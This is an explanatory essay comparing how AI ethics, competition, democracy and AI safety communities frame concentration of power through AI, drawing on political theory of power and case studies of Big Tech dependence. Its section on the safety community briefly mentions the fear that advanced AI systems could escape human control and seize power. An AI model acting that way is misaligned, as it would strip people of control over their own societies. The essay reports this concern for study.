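# How AI ethics, antitrust, democracy and AI safety communities frame the concentration of power through AI

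## The four communities and the AI supply chain

AI power concentration occurs when a few people or organizations gain a growing share of control over people, markets or states by owning or using artificial intelligence. Four communities of researchers and advocates warn about it, but they mostly focus on different dangers. AI ethics researchers are concerned about the dominance of a few large technology companies. Competition scholars focus on market power, which is a firm's ability to keep prices above the competitive level, or quality below it, without losing its customers. Democracy and human-rights groups worry about repression by governments. AI safety researchers, who study catastrophic risks from advanced AI, fear coups and permanent rule by a few.

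That last danger is called extreme power concentration, in which a very small group makes all the important decisions and nobody can effectively check it. Nothing like it exists today. According to *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, three men hold a combined fortune of about $1 trillion, and nearly six billion people live without free and fair elections. But no country earns more than a quarter of world income, and no company earns as much as 1%.

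### Who the communities are

The AI ethics community studies what AI systems and their makers are already doing to people. One of its main organisations, the AI Now Institute, was founded in 2017 and takes no money from companies. Another is the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Timnit Gebru launched in December 2021, a year after she lost her job as co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team. Google managers had asked her to retract a paper on the dangers of large language models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researcher Timnit Gebru launches Distributed AI Research Institute* (2021). The episode helps explain why the community distrusts research that companies pay for. DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021) says the institute aims to counter Big Tech's influence on how AI is made, with money from foundations such as Ford and MacArthur. In 2023,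 the AI Now Institute called for regulators to start by confronting the concentration of power in the tech industry. Its later survey of the field, *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), lists Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic as the key players. It identifies the losers as workers, immigrants and anyone else who is judged by an automated system and cannot contest the result. It bases its case on the past decade and the present, and says debates about "hypothetical worlds" draw attention away from both.

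The competition community consists mostly of antitrust officials, economists and lawyers, together with groups that campaign against monopoly. They came to AI after years of dealing with search engines and social media, where many of them believe governments acted too late. In November 2023 the Open Markets Institute published *AI in the Public Interest: Confronting the Monopoly Threat* (2023). The next month the Tech Oversight Project (2023) and ten other groups, including the American Economic Liberties Project, urged the US administration to do more against anti-competitive behaviour in AI. The heads of four competition authorities in the European Union, Britain and the United States followed in July 2024 with the *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (Vestager, Cardell and colleagues, 2024). They promised to use their powers before the risks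 became entrenched or the harm irreversible. They were concerned about harm to consumers, to rival firms that cannot get the inputs they need, and to writers and artists with too few buyers for their work. They look ahead over roughly one technological shift, which is long enough for a temporary lead to become a lasting one.

Freedom House, an American non-profit founded in 1941, is the most visible organisation in the democracy community, which also includes Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. The community turned its attention to digital authoritarianism, the use of digital technology by governments to watch, censor, manipulate and repress people, in response to what *The Rise of Digital Authoritarianism* (Shahbaz, 2018) described as a Chinese model of censorship and automated surveillance that other governments were copying. The report found that Chinese officials had held trainings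 or seminars on managing media and information with representatives of 36 of the 65 countries surveyed, while Chinese companies sold facial recognition to governments with poor human-rights records. AI became the central topic of Freedom House's yearly report in 2023, which found that the technology made surveillance, censorship and disinformation faster, cheaper and more effective (Taipei Times, 2023).

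The victims in these reports are protesters, journalists, bloggers and minorities such as the Uighurs. Freedom House scores countries every year and compares the results with its earlier scores. Vesteinsson (2026), in *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet*, recorded the sixteenth yearly decline in a row, with conditions worse in 16 of 38 countries. Freedom House paused its coverage of 34 other countries for that edition, so the latest figure covers fewer countries than earlier ones. The criticism extends to democracies such as the US, where Vesteinsson faulted federal agencies for their surveillance of online activists in Minnesota.

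The AI safety community grew out of the fear that advanced AI systems might escape human control and seize power themselves. Its members work in charities such as 80,000 Hours, in companies, and in government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. 80,000 Hours still considers an AI takeover the most pressing problem, but some of the same dynamics would also help people who control AI systems to seize power. Those people could be company executives, a head of state or a few officials, whoever commands the best systems. Almost everyone else would be harmed, because strikes and uprisings lose their force once machines do the work and the fighting. Many in this community expect AI systems far beyond human ability within about ten years. The harm could last indefinitely through lock-in, an arrangement of power so secure that later generations cannot undo it.

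| | AI ethics | Competition | Democracy and human rights | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main organisations | AI Now Institute, DAIR | Competition authorities, OECD, Open Markets Institute | Freedom House, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch | 80,000 Hours, UK AI Security Institute |
| When it took up AI and power | From 2017; Big Tech's power at the centre by 2023 | 2023–2024 | 2018 for automated surveillance, 2023 for generative AI | AI takeover first; dedicated work on human power grabs is recent |
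| Whom it fears | Big Tech and the AI companies that depend on it | Firms that control scarce inputs or access to customers | Repressive governments, and democracies that copy them | Any small group in command of the most capable AI |
| Who suffers | Workers, migrants, people whom automated systems judge | Consumers, rival firms, creators | Dissidents, journalists, minorities | Almost everyone, including later generations |
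| Span of years | The past decade and the present | The present and the next several years | Year by year, over about 16 years | The next decade, then indefinitely |
| Usual evidence | Case studies, company documents | Market data, economic models, court cases | Country scores, studies of surveillance | Scenarios, forecasts, trends in AI capability |

### Overlap and dissent

These are loose groups, and many people belong to more than one. Brennan and colleagues thank contributors including Gebru, Barry Lynn of the Open Markets Institute, Sarah Miller of the American Economic Liberties Project and Andrew Strait of the UK AI Security Institute. Commenting on a draft is a weak tie, but AI Now has stronger ties to the competition community. Its leaders advised the US Federal Trade Commission, one of the country's two antitrust agencies, on AI in 2021. Two years later, AI Now held a joint event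 on large-scale AI with the Open Markets Institute, according to the institute's *AI and the Public Interest*. The ethics and competition communities are closely connected, at least in Washington, and the AI safety community is more separate.

Tran (2025), in *The Age of AI Anxiety*, instead uses the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain's division of the field into three camps: accelerationists who want AI built fast, "safetyists" who fear catastrophe, and sceptics who see a normal technology with ordinary harms. Most of the ethics and competition people would count as sceptics, and the democracy groups have no obvious place. A clear advantage of this scheme is that it includes the people who oppose nearly all of these warnings. Tran's own work also shows that one person can belong to more than one community. She is a former fellow in AI governance at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative,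 an AI safety group, and she argues for an old antitrust remedy, separating chip makers from cloud companies and cloud companies from model developers.

Each community also has internal disagreements. In AI ethics, Gebru founded DAIR believing that AI can work for people if the right people shape it, whereas Brennan and colleagues want to "reclaim a positive agenda" for innovation that does not centre on AI. The antitrust community disagrees about what the harm is. Open Markets Institute's *Envisioning and Governing AI in the Public Interest* reflects the neo-Brandeisian view that concentrated private power is a political danger beyond its effect on prices, and it lists surveillance, manipulation and damage to journalism among the harms. The OECD's policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* is more cautious and leaves open, pending further analysis, whether concentration will harm competition.

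Regulation poses a problem for democracy groups because governments may misuse the laws they write against AI abuses. Vesteinsson describes a case in the Mexican state of San Luis Potosí, where authorities used new rules on AI fakes to detain two online journalists. The journalists had reported on a video in which a gang accused the governor of corruption. The governor said the video was AI-generated.

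The sharpest disagreement may be within AI safety. 80,000 Hours concedes that some concentration could make AI safer, because a developer without competitors has less reason to skimp on precautions. If fewer people had access to dangerous capabilities, fewer could misuse them, for instance to make biological weapons. 80,000 Hours does not find this decisive and calls the net effect on other AI risks unclear. People who think an AI takeover is much more likely than a human one may reach a different conclusion.

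### The layers of the supply chain

Much of the argument is about who controls which part of AI production. Companies produce AI in layers, and a firm that controls one layer can overcharge the firms that depend on it or refuse to supply them.

Chips are the bottom layer of the AI supply chain. Nvidia had 90 per cent of the market for graphics processing units, the chips on which most developers train their models, in the 2023 figures that the OECD cites. The next layer is the cloud companies, which fill data centres with these chips and rent out the capacity. Amazon, Microsoft and Google controlled roughly two-thirds of global cloud computing in 2025, according to Tran; the OECD's figure for the three largest providers in 2023 is 74 per cent. These two layers supply compute, the chips and data-centre capacity that developers need to train and run AI models.

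The next layer is the models. A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that its developer or others can adapt to many tasks. A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable models of its time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all frontier developers, but none of them dominates models as Nvidia dominates chips. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. It also tracks which models offer the best quality for their price. The number of developers with such a model has risen from 2 to 8 in three years, and most held their place for only a few months.

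Brennan and colleagues looked at much the same market in 2025 and saw little change in the key players, with OpenAI relying on Microsoft, and Anthropic on Amazon and Google. The two accounts are compatible, because a market can have many developers but few independent centres of power if the developers all rent computing power from the same few companies.

Applications are the products that people and businesses actually use, and OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known. Market shares are hard to pin down at this end of the chain. The last layer is distribution, meaning the browsers, search engines, phones and office software through which applications reach their users. Google is the dominant firm. After the US Department of Justice had proved that Google held an illegal monopoly in search, it asked for the sale of the Chrome browser, and OpenAI showed interest in buying it. For Brennan and colleagues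 this was a sign that AI start-ups cannot reach the public without Big Tech's infrastructure. (The OECD draws the chain a little differently: it counts data as a layer of its own and treats distribution as part of applications.)

Some firms operate in nearly every layer of the supply chain. Google, for example, designs chips, runs a cloud business, trains the Gemini models and owns Chrome. Such firms can favour their own products and make it hard for customers to leave, and the OECD warns that this can weaken competition even while prices fall. Entering the market is also expensive. The five largest US technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and the OECD cites a forecast that they will spend $660 billion in 2026.

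### Whether ordinary work helps with the extreme risk

Many people in governments, courts, universities and civil society work against ordinary concentrations of power, but very few work on the extreme version. 80,000 Hours knows of "a few dozen people at a handful of organisations" who are trying to prevent it, even fewer of them full-time. As of September 2025, it knew of one public grant programme, worth $4 million. 80,000 Hours is arguing for more recruits, and its figures cover only the people it has heard of, so they indicate only the order of magnitude. Even if the true number of people were ten times higher, the imbalance would be very large.

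The central question is therefore whether work against ordinary concentration, mostly by people who are not thinking about coups, also lowers the risk of extreme concentration, whatever the motives behind it. An antitrust case that leaves compute in more hands might make a seizure of power harder even if the lawyers involved don't believe superintelligence is possible. It might also make no difference, or make a seizure easier. The answer may well differ between routes to extreme concentration. 80,000 Hours gives the example of stronger government oversight of AI companies, which could make a power grab by a company harder and one by government officials easier.

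In a fictional scenario that 80,000 Hours uses to illustrate its fears, a US president proposes to block a merger that would give one company control of 60% of the compute behind American AI systems. Blocking the merger would be ordinary competition policy, but the proposal quietly fails after a council that already depends on one of the merging companies produces economic models that predict collapse. An invented scenario can't show how likely these events are, but it suggests that the timing of a remedy could matter as much as the remedy itself.

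The communities would also disagree about what counts as evidence. Brennan and colleagues point to cases such as New York's MyCity, where public money went into AI tools that did not work as promised. The OECD has a quality-adjusted price index for language models, which fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Freedom House scores countries out of 100 using 21 questions. 80,000 Hours reasons from expert surveys, historical coups and mechanisms that nobody has yet observed. An economist may regard a handful of failures in city government as anecdotal. Falling prices do not reassure a human-rights researcher if the police are buying the technology. The other three communities can all object that the safety community's scenarios have no observations behind them, and safety researchers reply that it will be too late to act once there are observations.

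For that reason, it makes sense to take the evidence one kind at a time, starting with case studies and documents, then market data and court cases, then comparisons between countries, and then scenarios. But the four communities use the word "power" differently, so we first need to clarify what each means by it.

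## What each community means by power

Suppose one company's AI model drafts most of a government's documents, from pension letters to new regulations, and officials read and sign the drafts. The company charges low prices and has never abused its position. Some people would say it has far too much power, while others would consider it a good supplier. They could agree on all the facts and still disagree, because they mean different things by "power" or object to different things about it.

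Real disputes about AI mix this kind of disagreement with disagreement about facts. Evidence can show whether the government could switch to another supplier within a month, but not whether an irreplaceable company is a problem even if it behaves well. Political theorists have argued about questions like the second since the 1950s, and their definitions of power help separate the two kinds of disagreement.

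### Definitions from political theory

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the American political scientist Robert Dahl gave the definition that many later writers start from: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Dahl measured the amount of power as a difference between two probabilities. If p₁ is the probability that B does something when A tries to bring it about, and p₂ is the probability when A does not try, then A's power over B in that matter is p₁ − p₂. Suppose a company's AI model drafts regulations for officials, who would include a certain tax exemption in 30 per cent of regulations on their own, but in 80 per cent when the model's draft contains it. The company's power over that clause is 0.8 − 0.3, or 0.5. If the officials would have written the same text anyway, the company's power is zero, however many documents the model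 drafts. How much power the company has is therefore an empirical question, but a hard one to answer, because someone would have to find out what officials would write without the model.

Critics thought Dahl had left out the less visible kinds of power. *The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) summarises their argument. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz pointed out in 1962 that power can keep an issue from coming up for decision. Steven Lukes added that it can shape what people want, so that they accept an arrangement as natural and never think of resisting it. Lukes's three dimensions of power are winning decisions, setting the agenda and shaping desires. Defenders of Dahl reply that his wording already covers all three, because an official who never considers an option is also doing something he would not otherwise do.

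Influence over the agenda may matter more to the drafting company than influence over any single decision. If the model keeps presenting the same three policy options, a minister never sees a fourth. Influence on desires is harder to establish, because officials who have absorbed the model's assumptions will sincerely say they agree with them, but experiments can help. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, cites research by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues in which people who wrote with a politically opinionated language model shifted their own opinions. If the drafting model had that effect on civil servants, the company would have power in Lukes's sense even if it had never overruled anyone.

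Structural power comes from an actor's position and may have effects without the actor doing anything. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) locates it in control over finance, supply chains, standards and cloud platforms, as well as models and data. A country can use AI everywhere without controlling any of these. This is a conceptual proposal that others have yet to test. The drafting company would have structural power if the government's archives, templates and staff training all depended on its product. Ministers might then avoid policies that could upset the company, even if nobody asked them to.

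Some theorists hold that social structures, such as class or race, have power over people even when no particular person exercises it. Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, accepts that structures often determine who has power over whom, but he holds that only agents exercise power.

For the Irish political philosopher Philip Pettit, one party can dominate another without ever interfering. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) quotes his three conditions for domination. The dominating party must have the capacity to interfere, be able to do so with impunity and at will, and be able to do so in choices that the other is in a position to make. The standard illustration is a slave whose kindly master never interferes. The slave can do as he pleases only as long as the master's mood lasts, and he will probably adjust his behaviour to keep it that way. Pettit also pictures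 freedom as having open doors and no doorkeeper who could close them with little or no penalty.

The drafting company can dominate the government even if its record is clean, because it could change how its model writes tomorrow or withdraw the service. It dominates the government, and through it the citizens, if it would face no consequences from the law, its contract or a rival for doing so, but not if officials can audit the drafts, sue, and move to another supplier quickly. Applying Pettit's definition therefore also requires facts, specifically about the company's accountability.

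Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, whom both Hamilton and Lazar cite, reject the idea and argue that people lose freedom through interference and the risk of it. On that view, a company that is very unlikely to interfere takes away very little freedom. Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argue that automation could even reduce domination, because an algorithm has no will of its own and leaves less to the discretion of a tired or prejudiced official. But they add that citizens must have equal influence over the people who run the algorithm, or it may just carry out its creators' wishes. Hamilton regards their argument as compatible with his own because of this condition, which the drafting company may not meet.

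### Lazar's two tests

Lazar's account is the most useful of these for AI because he explains in detail how people exercise power through software. He separates "power to", a person's ability to get things done, from "power over", a relation in which one party can affect another's life. AI increases both, but he concentrates on the second. People can exercise power over others through AI in three ways: by affecting their interests, as when a system allocates housing or informs a criminal sentence; by changing their options, as when software restricts how customers can use a film they have paid for; and by shaping their beliefs and desires through search results or feeds.

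Power is more worrying the greater its degree (how large the effects are), its scope (how much of a person's life it reaches) and its concentration (how many people are subject to the same agent). AI tends to increase all three. Lazar gives the example of COMPAS, Northpointe's program for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. In the past, anyone who wanted to influence bail decisions across several American jurisdictions had to go through legislatures and courts. Northpointe's chief executive can influence thousands of these decisions by choosing one definition of fairness over another.

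Lazar argues that good results don't fully justify such power. Even when used well, it leaves some people subject to others, makes them unequal, and takes decisions about their common life away from them. Good ends might outweigh these objections, but to answer them fully, the power must also be exercised in the right way and by the right people. People subject to it should be able to learn the reasons for a decision and contest it, and someone should be able to review the decision-makers and remove them for persistent misconduct. If an institution matters a great deal to people's lives, those who exercise power in it should get their authority from those people.

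Lazar illustrates this with contact tracing during the Covid-19 pandemic. Apps that notified people of an infection could work properly on most phones only through a Bluetooth protocol that Google and Apple had designed. The companies chose a decentralised version, which protected privacy but could not support the manual tracing that health authorities were doing. Lazar leaves open whether they struck the right balance between privacy and public health, but he argues that the public health authorities of democracies should have made the choice.

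The drafting company might do well on results and still fail both tests. A citizen whose pension letter is wrong needs to know why, and being told that a model wrote it does not explain the error. Officials keep their authority if they read the drafts critically and often change them, but if they sign whatever arrives, the company has acquired a role in government that nobody gave it. Lazar does not want to abolish this kind of power, however. His lecture *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) argues that it can be legitimate if it meets these standards.

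Another question is whether the power belongs to the company or to the model. Lazar thinks an AI system can itself have power over people if it substantially affects them, could do otherwise, and is not under anyone's effective control. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) goes further and treats some advanced systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, next to people, states and enterprises. Its claim is about what the systems do, and it leaves aside consciousness and personhood. However, a company could use this description to disclaim responsibility for its product.

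### How the communities use the word

AI ethics researchers mostly use "power" to mean structural and agenda-setting power. Brennan and colleagues argue that AI companies are reshaping the markets, institutions and infrastructure that public life depends on. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, adds that market concentration gives a few firms disproportionate influence over the ethical and policy frameworks that govern AI, and that these firms have strong reasons to resist environmental rules. These researchers would immediately see a problem with the drafting company, especially if it also drafted the rules on AI procurement.

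The competition community has two conceptions of power, and they give opposite answers about the drafting company. Under the narrower one, harm means higher prices or worse products for customers. The company charges little, so if its drafts are good there is nothing to remedy, even though it does a large share of the work. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, repeats the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration is not by itself a reliable measure of market power. A careful economist would still ask why the price is low. A low price is reassuring if competition keeps it low, but much less so if the company is waiting for its rivals to leave the market.

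The other conception goes back to Louis Brandeis, a justice of the US Supreme Court from 1916 to 1939. A well-known saying attributed to him is that a country can have democracy or wealth concentrated in a few hands, but not both. For neo-Brandeisians, the drafting company's prices matter little, because the company sees regulations before the public does and the government would find it awkward to investigate a supplier it can't do without. The low prices may have helped to create that dependence. Low prices settle the matter only on the narrower conception, because no other conception locates the harm in the price. Dahl, Lukes, Pettit and Lazar are all concerned with who can affect whom, and a company can gain power over others through a cheap service as well as an expensive one.

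Democracy and human-rights groups are concerned mainly with coercive state power, which fits Dahl's definition best. For example, a government threatens a journalist with prison, and the journalist drops the story. These groups would focus less on the company than on what the government is doing with its new capacity. A state that needs only a fraction of the staff to produce arrest warrants and asylum refusals has fewer clerks who might object. A low price makes this easier. But if the documents are harmless and the courts work, these groups may have little to say about the company.

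AI safety researchers usually use "power" to mean control over outcomes. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026), written for the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, defines power as an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favours, including when others resist. Stead and Hobbs borrow this definition from the sociologist Max Weber. The idea that power is control over what can happen is much older than AI. *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, which compares definitions from political science, contrasts Dahl's definition with one that treats power as the ability to restrict the possible outcomes.

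*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) formalizes a related idea. An agent's situation is a decision tree t, and L(t) is the set of probability distributions over outcomes that the agent can bring about from its start. Situation i gives the agent at least as much power as situation j if L(tⱼ) is a subset of L(tᵢ), and strictly more if L(tᵢ) also contains something that L(tⱼ) lacks. This is a "power to", since it doesn't mention other people. The drafting company gains power by this measure once it can slant the drafts, provided it keeps all its earlier options. If it gives up some of them in exchange, such as working for foreign governments, neither set contains the other and the definition doesn't rank the two situations.

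Having such an option falls far short of the catastrophe the safety community fears. For Stead and Hobbs, extreme concentration has three components: AI enables a small group to acquire power, the group uses it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. The drafting company may meet part of the first condition. Stead and Hobbs list government dependence on AI services as a possible source of leverage, and say wider dependence on AI could help entrench power. But they also say that power causes harm only when it is exercised in a way that disempowers others, which this company has not done. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is similarly cautious, and asks anyone who predicts catastrophe from concentration to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available corrections fail.

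The safety researchers disagree here with Pettit, who considers the citizens already unfree. Stead and Hobbs would treat the company as a risk, and how much effort it deserves would depend on how likely and how severe the abuse would be. Both sides might support the same remedy, such as audits and a second supplier, but they would disagree about whether it was needed if abuse were very unlikely.

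The match between communities and concepts is loose in several places:

- **AI ethics and antitrust.** *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024), an ethics paper about search, opens its discussion of concentrated power with the saying attributed to Brandeis. It also warns that autocratic governments could take advantage of a platform whose owners behave responsibly, which is closer to the democracy groups' concern.
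- **Democracy groups.** Censorship and propaganda work on agendas and beliefs, so Lukes describes them better than Dahl does. A surveillance law that the police have not yet used is a case for Pettit.
- **AI safety.** *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) covers corporate control of cloud computing and state surveillance together, including surveillance by democracies.

Writers use "domination" in different senses. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) reports a scheme by the philosopher Adam Bales in which "domination" means that AI systems actively exercise power over humans, whereas Pettit's definition doesn't require anyone to exercise power. The paper itself defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, and points out that people can lose it without anyone else gaining it. For example, if the drafting service failed and no official remembered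 how to write a regulation, the government would lose control without the company gaining anything.

### Attempts to measure power

Kim and colleagues, who include Lazar, presented the most direct proposal for measuring these differences at the 2025 AIES conference on AI, ethics and society. Their AI Power Disparity Index would cover at least four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. For each pair, it would describe A's power over B along six dimensions, most of them from Dahl:

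- the resources that A can draw on (bases)
- the ways in which A can use them (means)
- the parts of B's behaviour that A can affect (scope)
- how far A can change the probability of each action (degree)
- what it costs A to exert influence
- what it costs B to comply or refuse

Kim and colleagues want to choose the indicators by the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously several times and see a summary of the group's views after each round. Without anonymity, a professor or a technology executive might intimidate someone from a small charity. They compare their plan with V-Dem, which rates how democratic countries are, and with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index of market concentration. They don't aim for equal power, since a government ought to have more power to make laws than a company does.

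The index is only a design so far, with no scores. Kim and colleagues conclude that the largest disparities lie between the technology sector and everyone else, but they infer this from trends such as rising private investment. They acknowledge that the dimensions may not be comparable and that the indicators will be rough. For example, the number of press releases an organisation issues is weak evidence of whether it sets the political agenda. Another problem is that they focus on "episodic" power, meaning power that someone exercises. The drafting company's resources would show up in the index, but its unused ability to interfere, which is what troubles Pettit, might hardly register.

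*Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2025) presents the AI Pluralism Index, which scores AI producers on how far the people affected by their systems can shape them. The index covers participatory governance, inclusivity and diversity, transparency, and accountability. Where public evidence is missing, Mushkani reports a lower-bound score, a score based only on the known evidence, and how much that evidence covers. The index is close to Lazar's tests of how power is exercised and by whom. It doesn't measure how much power a producer has, so a tiny firm that consults nobody could score as badly as a giant.

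*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) measures something narrower, which is whether AI models help users who want power. It tests 24 models on three kinds of request. The models refused 3.1 per cent of requests to gain power at nobody's expense, 14.5 per cent of requests to reduce someone else's power, and 23.6 per cent of requests to take power from someone else. For that last kind, refusals rose from 13.8 per cent when the target was an individual to 41.3 per cent when it was a society. The results show that refusals depend on who would lose power. However, each request comes from a single user (a person or, in one version, an AI agent) who asks outright for a shift in power, so the test does not cover a company gradually becoming indispensable to a government.

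Broader studies can blur the meaning of power. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, puts the centralisation of power and the unfair distribution of benefits into a single category, so an expert who fears dictatorship and one who fears inequality could rank it equally high. One comment in the study cites the ten largest companies' 38 per cent share of the S&P 500 stock index, but that figure reflects what investors expect and is only indirectly about power.

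Even within a single industry, measured concentration depends on what one counts. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) applies the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which runs from near 0 to 1, to business ties between companies and finds 0.054 for computing and hardware, the equivalent of about 18 firms of equal size. Applied to market share in graphics processors, the index would be at least 0.81, the equivalent of little more than one firm, because Nvidia alone holds 90 per cent. Both figures can be correct, because a company can have many business partners who all depend on the same supplier. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026) notes that the index leaves out an actor's position in a network and the coalitions it could form. The drafting company's power would come mostly from its position.

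## Case studies and documents on Big Tech's control of AI

AI ethics researchers think real companies already hold positions like that of the hypothetical company drafting a government's documents. They argue that AI is a form of corporate power. AI researchers came to measure progress by scale, meaning more data and computing power. Only a few firms own enough of either, so they can steer what the whole field works on. Their customers, including welfare offices, employers and police forces, then use the systems on people who cannot refuse them.

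Most of the evidence comes from contracts, company filings, funding records, lawsuits and journalism. It supports some parts of the argument much better than others, and is probably weakest in connecting Big Tech's control of data and computers to the harm people suffer at welfare offices.

### Why scale favours a few firms

Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the AI Now Institute and is now president of the messaging service Signal, traced the history of Big Tech's control of AI in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021). In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Its methods were decades old, but its builders had more labelled images and faster chips than earlier researchers. Whittaker argues that large technology companies gained the most because their businesses had already given them data and computers on that scale. University researchers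 who wanted to keep up needed the companies' money, data or machines. She compares them to the American scientists who depended on military funding during the Cold War.

In the AI Now Institute's 2023 report, *Confronting Tech Power*, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West describe three advantages that keep the large firms ahead. First, they have data on people's behaviour, and they buy other companies to get more. Microsoft threatened to restrict access to its Bing search data for customers who used it to build rivals to GPT-4. Second, they have computing power, which was so scarce in 2023 that Microsoft rationed servers among its own teams to have enough for OpenAI's GPT-4. Third, governments treat them as strategic assets in the rivalry with China, which makes it harder to restrain them. Kak and Myers West call AI start-ups "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech" because they rent servers from the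 large firms and compete to be bought by one of them.

They would make companies show that a product does no harm before selling it, much as drug makers must. They distrust policies that rely on outside audits, because these leave someone other than the company to find the harm.

Brennan and colleagues updated this account two years later with the terms of particular deals. Microsoft had a right to 20 per cent of OpenAI's revenue, and OpenAI paid Microsoft more than $1 billion a year for services. The papers CoreWeave filed for its stock-market listing showed that this new cloud company, in which Nvidia has invested, was deep in debt and depended almost entirely on customers such as Microsoft, the same firms it was trying to compete with. Documents like these are good evidence of dependence, because a company has legal reasons to describe its risks accurately to investors. But they go out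 of date quickly. OpenAI's deal with Microsoft was no longer exclusive by the time Brennan and colleagues described it.

Brennan and colleagues also call the pursuit of scale a choice that the industry could have made differently. A test came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled OpenAI's latest at a fraction of the computing cost. They think this changed little, because cloud companies profit from scarcity if computing power stays scarce and from greater use if models become cheaper to run. This may be correct, but an argument in which the same companies win either way is hard to test. Evidence against it would have to come from elsewhere, such as a developer that built its own data centres and reached the public without a larger firm's help.

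### Industry's influence on research

The claim that companies steer AI research has better quantitative support than most claims about Big Tech's control of AI. In *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023), Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found that about 70 per cent of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. Industry built 96 per cent of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11 per cent in 2010. The share of papers at leading conferences with an industry co-author grew more slowly, from 22 per cent in 2000 to 38 per cent in 2020.

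*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, categorises the reasons researchers gave for their work in 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, half from 2008–09 and half from 2018–19. The most common values were performance, generalisation, efficiency and novelty. Only 15 per cent of the papers connected the project to a need in society, and 1 per cent discussed possible harm. The share with at least one corporate author rose from 24 to 55 per cent over the decade. The sample stops before 2020, when one of the two conferences began asking authors for a statement on the broader impact of their work. A paper about a faster training method may also lack any discussion of society simply because it is a technical paper.

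*The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, used public records to study the funding of computer science faculty at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. More than half of those whose funding could be established had received money from Big Tech. The paper compares this with the tobacco industry's support for friendly scientists. The comparison shows that the two industries used similar methods, but the funding figures can't show that the money changed anyone's conclusions. Gebru's dispute with Google over her paper on language models is more direct evidence that a company can interfere with research it dislikes, though it is a single case and concerns an employee rather than a funded academic.

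### "Open" models

In *Open (For Business)* (2023), David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Whittaker dispute the hope that openly released models will loosen this control. Companies call a model open when outsiders can download it, even if they keep the training data secret or restrict its use. Meta's licence for Llama 2, for example, required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. A free model doesn't come with the computers to run it at scale, the workers who labelled the data, or a way to reach customers. The company that releases it also gets free improvements from outside developers, who become used to its tools.

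This is a fair description of who benefits, but I think it understates how much a downloadable model helps the people who depend on it. A government that runs its drafting model on its own servers doesn't have to worry that the supplier will change or withdraw it overnight. It would be less exposed to domination in Pettit's sense, even though the supplier would still decide what the next model looks like.

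Brennan and colleagues have similar doubts about small models, which some technologists and civil society groups prefer because they do less harm to the climate and to privacy. Microsoft, Apple, Meta and Google all released small models while continuing to build the largest ones. The dispute continued with Scott (2026), who argues in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* that two industry letters that seem to contradict each other point to the same future.

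### People who cannot refuse the system

Brennan and colleagues write that institutions mostly use AI "on us, not by us", and they collect cases from more than a decade. Michigan spent $47 million on an automated system to detect benefit fraud. The state accused more than 60,000 residents, and 70 per cent of the system's determinations were wrong. From 2013 the Dutch government used an algorithm that treated nationality as a risk factor in claims for childcare benefits. Officials falsely accused tens of thousands of people of fraud, many of them on low incomes, and some lost their benefits.

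Epic is the leading supplier of electronic medical records in the United States. It advertised its tool for predicting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, as 80 per cent accurate. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the tool without checking this figure, and Epic's incentive programme rewarded adoption. Researchers at the University of Michigan later measured the tool's accuracy at 63 per cent and found that false alarms drew doctors away from other patients. Epic disputed the findings but eventually overhauled the tool.

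Some of the cases involve deliberate choices rather than errors. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement used a risk score to help decide whom to detain. At several points the agency set the score so that it would not recommend release for anyone, and in 2020 it faced a lawsuit over this. A more accurate model would not have helped the detainees, because the agency had already ruled out recommending release.

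Together these cases show how the harm happens. An agency buys a system relying on the supplier's claims, staff treat its output as a finding, and the person affected doesn't know what to appeal against. Brennan and colleagues point out that we know about the benefit cases because victims realised something was wrong and went to court, and that most uses of AI stay hidden. The true number of failures is therefore higher than the number of known cases. But systems that work properly don't lead to lawsuits either, so these cases can't be used to estimate the failure rate.

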